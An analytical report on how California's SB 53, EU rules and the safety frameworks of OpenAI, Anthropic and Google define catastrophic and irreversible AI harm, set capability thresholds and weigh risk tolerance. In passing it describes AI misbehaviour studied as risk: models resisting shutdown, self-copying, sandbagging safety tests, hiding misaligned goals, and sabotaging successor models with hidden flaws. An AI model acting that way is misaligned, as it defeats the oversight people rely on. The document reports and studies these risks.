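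**The cyberattack.** If the attackers destroyed or stole $400 million of data and money, and the other $2.6 billion was lost sales, the event falls $600 million short of California's line on an ordinary reading, because lost sales aren't lost property. A lawyer could reply that property includes intangible property and that some of the lost contracts qualify. July's phrase, "rights in money or property", would have made that argument easier. But the size of the loss only matters if the model acted on its own or escaped control, not if criminals supervised the attack throughout. European companies have to assess cyber offence as a systemic risk whether or not people are in charge, and $400 million of damage would probably count as serious harm to property.

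An AI system could change who wins a national election without injuring anyone or destroying anything. California's definition would not cover this, but the Code of Practice would, as harmful manipulation. The European definition with the lowest threshold for deaths, that of a "serious incident", is less certain to cover it. The manipulation would have to breach obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, such as the rules on personal data. A campaign that persuaded millions of people with false but lawful messages might not count.

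### The case for a high line

A numerical threshold is most valuable in a law that lets the government stop a product. Officials who could suspend any model that harmed "the society as a whole" could suspend one because they disliked its answers about the president. Requiring them to show a danger to more than 50 people makes that abuse harder. Hashim thinks fear of this kind of abuse explains Anthropic's draft, since the company has been in conflict with the Trump administration. The argument is much weaker for a law like SB 53, which requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, because companies need little protection from having to write reports.

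Another argument for setting a high line is that laws doing so have passed. CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed while moderate ones became law, but it mainly compares their duties, such as outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 1047 would have imposed far heavier duties than SB 53, so its failure doesn't show that legislators would have rejected a lower line in a law as light as SB 53.

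The casualty threshold is hard to apply because companies have to use it before a disaster, when there are no casualties to count. No test can show that a model would help someone kill 60 people and not 40. A nerve agent made with a model's help could kill 40 people or 60, depending on the wind and the size of the crowd. For weapons like these, lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 probably changed very little. The list of conduct and the single-incident rule exclude far more than the threshold does.

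### What the single-incident rule leaves out

Suppose a model, with nobody supervising it, tricks 20,000 people out of $60,000 each. The total is $1.2 billion, above California's threshold, and theft by false pretence is on the list of crimes. But if each fraud is a separate incident, the largest loss is $60,000. July's wording would have allowed adding up the losses as one scheme. The fraud wouldn't count under Anthropic's draft, even as a single theft of $1.2 billion, because theft isn't among the listed causes.

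California's SB 53 leaves out many of the harms that people choose most often in surveys, however large those harms are. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". CalMatters adds that the law doesn't apply to systems that governments use to score people, which can lead to a false accusation of fraud or the loss of a benefit. A government could harm millions of people this way without causing any deaths.

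If legislators deleted the single-incident rule without saying which harms to add together, every popular product would cross the line. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have more than 50 who come to serious harm in any year, whatever it tells them. Legislators would therefore need to specify a period and require evidence that the product had caused the extra harm. The July draft was a reasonable compromise because it let prosecutors and companies add up only related harms.

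Legislators can also set the line without using numbers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the most powerful developers to submit models for federal testing before release to the market. The bill's "adverse AI incidents" include a significant erosion of civil liberties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright, which would base the line on capability rather than harm.

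A high threshold for catastrophe does little damage while other laws cover the harms it leaves out. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI over suicides, for example, relied on consumer protection law, which has no minimum number of victims. A high threshold does much more damage if the same bill removes those other laws, as some feared the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would do. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the draft did nothing about fraud, discrimination, deepfakes or harm to young people's mental health while taking away states' means of dealing with them, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

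That objection is now somewhat weaker. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on frontier AI, but not those on child safety. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. If one of these three passed, a state could still set a lower threshold, or one that counts harm over several years.

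## How do AI developers decide that a model could cause catastrophe?

California's law defines catastrophic risk but leaves developers to decide which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to pose one. The largest companies had already begun doing this in voluntary policies, which legislators later drew on. The companies specify a severity of harm, some in words and some in numbers, but they tie their safeguards to what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share.

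### The harm each company has in mind

OpenAI gives one of its two definitions in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

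In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. These figures match California's law, except that the law also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet this threshold but fall far short of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophe differently, because it uses the newer one to show that it obeys the law and the *Preparedness Framework* to set out its own approach to the most serious risks.

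In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and declines to adopt any statutory definition. It gives as examples "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deals with California's legal definition in another document.

The plain meaning of "catastrophic" is unclear. Most people would use the word for an attack that killed 5,000 people, though such an attack wouldn't threaten human existence or, probably, any global system. Anthropic is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons, which count only if their consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Governments have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths, which is 140,000 times California's threshold of 50, and estimates of the true toll are much higher.

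Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" but not severe harm. A model that could contribute to severe harm reaches a "critical capability level". In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked capability level" for significant harm, with lighter requirements. The April version was still the newest in September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

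It matters whether a weapon that might kill 500 people counts as severe harm or only significant harm. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, did not define the threshold for severe harm in a 2025 safety paper and said that society should set it. That position is reasonable, but Google has to classify models before society sets the threshold, so its own staff decide for now.

### What OpenAI chooses to track

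OpenAI applies five tests before it tracks a risk closely, which means testing models for it and preparing safeguards in advance:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in its definition.
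- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can remedy it.

Three kinds of ability qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Only one of these tests concerns how bad the harm is, so the others can exclude harms of any size. Mass unemployment could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably fail the last test, because the losses would build up over years and governments could compensate the workers. The omission of nuclear weapons is more surprising. OpenAI lists them only as a subject for research and says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

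Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, since a threshold has no effect if nobody can test whether a model has reached it. But it also means OpenAI's list of risks partly reflects what the company can measure. The company makes up for some of this by researching abilities that don't yet qualify for the list, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to underperform deliberately in safety tests.

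### From a biological weapon to a safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is a good example to follow from beginning to end, because the company has published a lot about how it worked in practice.

Anthropic starts with the harm it wants to prevent, an attack with a weapon that has "serious potential for catastrophic damages", though it doesn't put a number on those damages. Many people who might want to carry out such an attack lack the skill, which a model could supply. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

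Anthropic can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it has to use safer tests. The quickest ones check what a model knows about biology. They are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it, because a model that gets basic questions wrong is unlikely to be much use to a novice, but one that gets them all right might still fail to guide that person through laboratory work.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that the test results aren't strong evidence that it is high either. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

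In May 2025, Anthropic activated the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, without waiting to be certain they were needed. They include classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also controls which trusted users can get exemptions, pays people who find ways round the classifiers, and guards the model's weights against theft. OpenAI has similarly treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

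Developers don't use the size of the catastrophe after the first step. If Anthropic decided that catastrophe begins at 10,000 deaths instead of a million, it would still run the same biology tests and use the same classifiers. OpenAI's two documents support this. Their severity thresholds differ by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and 200 for money, but their biological thresholds are worded almost identically.

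The companies' thresholds for weapons differ more in whom the model helps and what they compare it with. Google's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together:

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | People with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
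| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | No baseline given |
| Google, CBRN level 1, as reported by Rijo | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Manage without one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
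| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce one from start to finish | No baseline given |

A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, each one looks almost harmless compared with the model before it. But the fifth raises that chance by ten points compared with the tools of 2021.

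Google uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it may compare the model with its rivals when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Every model could add little risk when judged separately, and judging models this way also allows the least careful company to lower the standard for the rest.

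The thresholds also differ in when they require safeguards. At "High", OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases the model. At "Critical", where it thinks a new biological threat could cause millions of deaths, it must also have them during development. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it wrote the framework, and said it would halt further development until it had.

### A threshold that Anthropic has crossed

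A threshold for biological weapons is one step removed from harm. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is further removed, because faster research doesn't injure anyone directly. The company is concerned that using AI to speed up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, through more computing power and better algorithms. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, multiplying effective scale by 81 rather than 18.

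The company had trouble applying this threshold throughout 2026. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down, however much slower progress would have been without it. This fits the threshold's purpose of identifying when AI begins to improve itself faster and faster, but Anthropic was rewriting the definition while its models were getting close to the threshold.

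METR published two assessments in November, after Anthropic gave it access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. These findings are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning.

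Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, was less hesitant in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the published version that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

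Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing of 10 November, which bases the decision on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not believe the model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

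Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any later Risk Report (its regular account of the dangers its models pose) that covers a model this capable and leaves important information out of its public version. It has to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

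OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's threshold is its "Critical" level for self-improvement, which requires either an AI researcher better than any human one or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. This level is harder to reach than Anthropic's. If AI tripled the pace of progress, for example, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's test of speed. The consequence of reaching OpenAI's level is stricter, however, because OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

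Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic make the final decision in most of these cases. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### Why companies seldom give a probability

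A company could instead state the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept and estimate whether a model's risk exceeds it. Researchers who scored companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 found that the frameworks rarely expressed risk tolerance as a probability.

The main defence is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of unprecedented events well. Google comes close to this argument when it warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic similarly says that testing can't yet establish whether a model has passed a threshold. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives a different reason not to treat the danger as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects comparing AI development to a roll of the dice because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments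 choose to do.

The risk is worth estimating even though, as Amodei rightly says, it isn't fixed. A company can estimate the risk of releasing a model with its present safeguards, then estimate it again with stronger ones. Any reduction is a reason to adopt the stronger safeguards. A better reason for caution about the numbers is that there is no record of AI catastrophes, which is why Koessler and colleagues advised against letting such estimates settle decisions.

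But companies can't avoid judging probability entirely. Even setting a biological threshold at novices rather than experts involves guessing how many people in each group would attempt an attack. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

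Anthropic often expresses its judgements in words rather than numbers. In the headings of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it calls it "very unlikely" that its models have an unnoticed, severe and pervasive tendency to pursue the wrong goals. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of the hidden tendency and a 60% chance that precautions would prevent the harm, which leaves at most a 0.4% chance of catastrophe by this route. Another might read them as 5% and 55%, which leaves up to 2.25%, more than five times as much. If both readers thought the risk should be no higher than 1%, the first would approve the model and the second might not, but they couldn't tell from the headings that they disagreed. Numbers would show readers what Anthropic's judgement was, though they wouldn't make it more accurate.

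### From one company's risk to the whole industry's

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, set limits on the risk from its own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated Anthropic's plans for itself, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic can't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

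One reason is that the thresholds hadn't worked as Anthropic hoped. It had expected that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and governments were slow to act anyway. Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards that later levels would need. It cited a RAND report that called protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies.

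The deeper reason is a collective action problem. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. If one of them stops, the total falls to 4%. But if its customers and researchers move to the other four, which have weaker safeguards and now develop AI faster, each of those might add 1.5 points. The total would then rise to 6%, and the pause would have made everyone less safe. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

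The argument depends on how much more dangerous the other companies would become, which is hard to know, and the company making it has a commercial interest in believing it. Any developer that considers itself more careful than average can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to the old commitment more easily. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the same day as the new version, anticipates that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

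Anthropic must still acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, must also approve the Risk Report.

Google also says that some of its precautions will protect society only if all the relevant companies take similar ones. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. Those bodies would need one definition of catastrophic harm for every company. If they used the "plain meaning" that Anthropic uses for itself, they would end up arguing over what that meaning was.

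## When is harm from AI regarded as irreversible?

People usually call a harm irreversible when nobody can undo it or recover from it in the time that matters to them, which can be anything from a few days to the rest of human history. Any shared definition of catastrophic harm would also have to settle how much permanence matters, because a death toll doesn't measure it. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered after well over a century. A dictatorship that used AI to find every opponent before they could organise might never end, even if it killed very few people.

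### Losing the future

Philosophers who study existential risk set the strictest criteria. Bostrom counts a loss short of extinction as existential only if it is both permanent and drastic. A famine that set the world back fifty years would not qualify, because the setback, though drastic, would be temporary. Nor would the loss of a single language, which is permanent but not drastic on this scale.

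In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. These include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. He excludes new dark ages, however terrible, so a war that killed 500 million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify.

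In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord counts harm as irreversible even when there is "some remote chance of recovery", and he leaves the exact thresholds vague.

A dictatorship would find it hard to meet even this looser standard. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 500 years is below 1%. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep the yearly chance close to zero. Past dictators have died, quarrelled with their generals or given orders that soldiers refused to carry out. AI makes a permanent regime easier to imagine because it might replace the soldiers and watch the generals, but anyone who predicts such a regime has to explain how it would deal with every weakness of this kind.

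*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe by what eventually happens or by the prospects at the time. Under the first definition, a regime that looks unshakeable but falls after 300 years was only a very long disaster, while under the second it could have been an existential catastrophe that humanity was lucky to escape. Ord's allowance for a remote chance of recovery fits the second definition, which is also the only one of much use to a government, since governments have to act before the eventual outcome is known.

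Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by the loss of future value. They think this approach depends on ethical assumptions that most people don't share, including utilitarianism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future. The objection is stronger against how the definition ranks harms than against which harms it includes. Someone who gives no weight to the distant future still has good reason to fear extinction or a permanent dictatorship, because either would hurt people alive today. But that person has much less reason to rank them far above a recoverable disaster that kills billions.

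### Why permanence needs its own evidence

The October 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates recoverable catastrophe from three permanent outcomes. In extinction, no humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous, healthy and prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it.

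Evidence that AI could cause a disaster doesn't establish that the harm would be irreversible. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors. Anyone arguing that it could cause irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors would never reorganise, even into a society quite unlike today's. Two disasters with the same death toll could end differently if one spared the knowledge and organisation needed for rebuilding and the other destroyed them. Grey and Segerie describe a collapse with no later recovery as possible but extremely improbable.

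The analysis treats disempowerment as existential only when people have permanently lost the ability to challenge a machine's decisions, change the system's objectives or replace the system. Handing many decisions to machines doesn't meet that standard by itself, because people can take those decisions back while they still have these options. People could lose the options and still keep formal authority. Ministers, for example, might still sign orders that they had no practical way to refuse.

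Calling a harm irreversible is always partly a forecast, even when the harm has already happened. Officials can count the deaths after a disaster, but they can't observe whether the damage is permanent, because a society that hasn't recovered after 100 years might recover after 200.

### Sudden and gradual routes

Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than several events whose combined effect is bad. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The views differ on how disaster comes about, but the result could be equally permanent under either.

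She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, democracies have adopted mass surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
2. None of these problems threatens civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.
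3. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.
4. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable. People who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and AI failures spread through hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Because of its single-incident rule, California's law could cover the attack on the grids but not the years of damage that made the attack so destructive.

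The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario would have to be permanent to be existential, and permanence is the weakest part of her argument. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be worldwide, but it doesn't explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

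Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route with no final crash. In their argument, people could lose their influence even if AI improved only in small steps and no system ever tried to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers and governments have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need has given them a reason to keep people educated, healthy and fairly content.
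2. AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions, because it does both more cheaply or better. The reason to look after people weakens.
3. AI also produces a growing share of culture. What spreads may be whatever best exploits human weaknesses.
4. Governments hand over administration too. The state may become more effective while citizens have less say in it.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. People without economic power have less political influence, for example, and so less chance of changing how the economy works.
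6. Eventually people can't reverse the process, even if nearly everyone wants to.

In this account, each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that refused to automate might go bankrupt, and a ministry that kept slower human officials might serve its citizens worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which widespread use of AI leaves people without jobs and then unable to afford basic needs. No single system or event is to blame for this harm, so safeguards on one dangerous model would do little against it. The paper places much of the remedy in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

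The main objection is that people notice slow change and fight it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people in real societies reinterpret what is happening to them, organise, and change course. He borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The lawsuits against OpenAI and the bills in Congress are early examples of this kind of reaction.

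Jedlička overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of the accumulative route includes partial recoveries, and she expects society's capacity to correct itself to shrink over time, not to be missing from the start. One of her loops also includes the resistance he asks for. Citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions end up weaker. Jedlička himself thinks that people's anticipation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

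His objection is stronger against the early steps of gradual disempowerment than against the last one. If 10,000 warehouse workers strike today, deliveries stop and the employer has to negotiate, but if they protest after robots have taken over the warehouse, the parcels still go out. Noticing the problem therefore helps only if people react while they still have some way of making others listen. Kulveit and colleagues evidently think people can still do so, since they call for regulation, international coordination and more research, and don't present disempowerment as inevitable.

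### "Irreversible" in company policies and EU law

AI companies and the EU need a test that they can apply to particular models and incidents, so they use narrower ideas of irreversibility:

| Source | Wording | What is lost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | A failed world with "no way back" | Most of humanity's potential | All future generations |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Part of the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe | From the sabotage onwards, even if no catastrophe follows |
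| OpenAI | Severe harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable" | Thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars | As long as no feasible remedy exists |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A service such as electricity or water | Not specified |

OpenAI's wording covers harm that is either sudden or irremediable, so permanence matters only for harms that arrive slowly. A sudden attack qualifies even if the world recovers within a year. Gradual disempowerment could qualify as irremediable in principle, but in practice OpenAI would have to conclude that no remedy was feasible while governments still had several left to try.

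Anthropic's wording can apply before anyone has been harmed. Suppose a model that helps with safety research plants a hidden flaw in its successors, and this raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. Researchers can reverse the damage if they find the flaw and retrain the successors, but if copies of a flawed model have already leaked, nobody can recall them all, and some of the extra risk remains. The sabotage would meet Anthropic's description even if the catastrophe never happened. Under this wording, as under the definitions based on prospects that Greaves discusses, a worse outlook is itself a loss.

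The EU's phrase about irreversible disruption is the hardest to take literally. Read that way, it would hardly ever apply, because engineers can eventually rebuild almost any grid. Even if an AI agent cut off a city's electricity for nine days, the disruption would count as reversible once the power came back. A more sensible reading would cover damage that operators can't repair by restarting the system, such as burnt-out transformers that take months to replace. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company has two days to make its first report of such a disruption, so it may have to judge whether the damage is irreversible before the power is back.

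### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Ord sees an enormous difference between a disaster that kills most people and one that kills everyone, because only the first leaves a future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether the public agrees. Participants ranked three outcomes adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100%.

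People who see a greater difference between 80% and 100% of humanity dying than between no one and 80% dying regard extinction as uniquely bad. Their choice would be strange if only the number of deaths mattered, because in a world of 8 billion people, killing 80% means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds 1.6 billion.

Schubert and colleagues ran the experiment on 1,251 British participants and then on 855 Americans, and randomly gave each person one of five versions. The table shows the share who saw extinction as uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected:

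| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and happy future follows unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the basic version were statistically significant except the one among Americans for the sterility version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. Among University of Oxford students, 37% saw extinction as uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% did in the version with a happy future. The team also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected in the basic version, 24 (86%) saw extinction as uniquely bad. The sample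 was tiny and came from an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, but the gap between 86% and 23% is too large to attribute to chance. It supports Cremer and Kemp's claim that people in this field have unusual values, though it doesn't show which group is right.

The basic version doesn't tell participants whether the survivors would recover. Someone who assumes that civilisation could never recover from losing 80% of its people has good reason to think that loss almost as bad as extinction, however much they care about the future. The reminder mentions the possibility of recovery, and the version with the happy future says outright that humanity recovers. Some of the increase may therefore come from people learning that the lesser disaster was reversible, rather than from valuing the future more. Neglect can't be the whole explanation either, since even after the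 reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead was greater than the gap between 80% dead and extinction.

No independent team seems to have repeated this comparison. The closest work is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies in the United States and China. It didn't ask about near-extinction, and Caviola also worked on the original comparison. In its three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. In an earlier study by Schubert's team, 78% of Americans called extinction bad.

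Coleman and colleagues also gave American participants a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two concern permanent losses. People seem to care about permanence when a question brings it to mind, but they have many other concerns. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues for society to work on, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

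### Permanent for whom?

People who focus on the victims can rightly call a harm irreversible even if humanity recovers from it. Europe recovered from the Black Death as new people were born, but every death was irreversible. Parents who have lost a teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot are right to call the harm permanent, and a philosopher who says humanity can recover from it doesn't contradict them.

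Courts have a related idea, irreparable harm, which broadly means harm that money can't adequately compensate for. Idaho's complaint against OpenAI lists the loss of loved ones alongside the collapse of civilisation. Both may be irreparable in this sense, but only the collapse of civilisation could come close to meeting Ord's test.

A lost trade is permanent in a weaker sense. If AI takes over the work of a 55-year-old translator, the country may adjust within a generation, as young people train for other jobs. The translator has perhaps ten working years left, so an adjustment that takes thirty comes too late. Much of this harm can be remedied, unlike a death. A pension would replace the income, and a new job might restore some of the status. Whether the loss is permanent depends partly on whether anyone pays for those remedies, and under gradual disempowerment people like the translator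 would have less and less power to demand them.

Harm during childhood is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because a person may recover from it even though nobody can undo it. Someone who confided mostly in a chatbot from age 10 to 16 can't have those years again, but might still learn to make close friends at 20. Nobody knows yet how often people recover, because the children who have grown up with chatbots are still too young for long-term studies to show it.

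Millions of harms like these could be permanent for the people who suffer them without being permanent for humanity. They would begin to threaten humanity's future if they also removed the means of recovery. This could happen if AI took over institutions, a whole generation grew up without learning to run them, and the last people who knew how died. Humanity could also suffer permanent harm without any injury to individuals that a court could compensate, as in a prosperous world where everyone lives a long, comfortable life but humans have permanently lost power.

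## How likely must a catastrophe be before the risk is unacceptable?

People can agree on what would count as a catastrophe, and on whether anyone could recover from it, and still disagree about whether to run the risk. They may have different forecasts of how likely the catastrophe is, or different risk tolerances, meaning how high a likelihood they will accept. Better forecasts can't settle a disagreement about risk tolerance. For example, two friends might both think there is a 1% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, but one would accept that chance for the sake of new medicines, while the other wouldn't accept even a 0.1% chance.

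### What forecasters expect

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public gave the lowest median estimate, 35%, compared with 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

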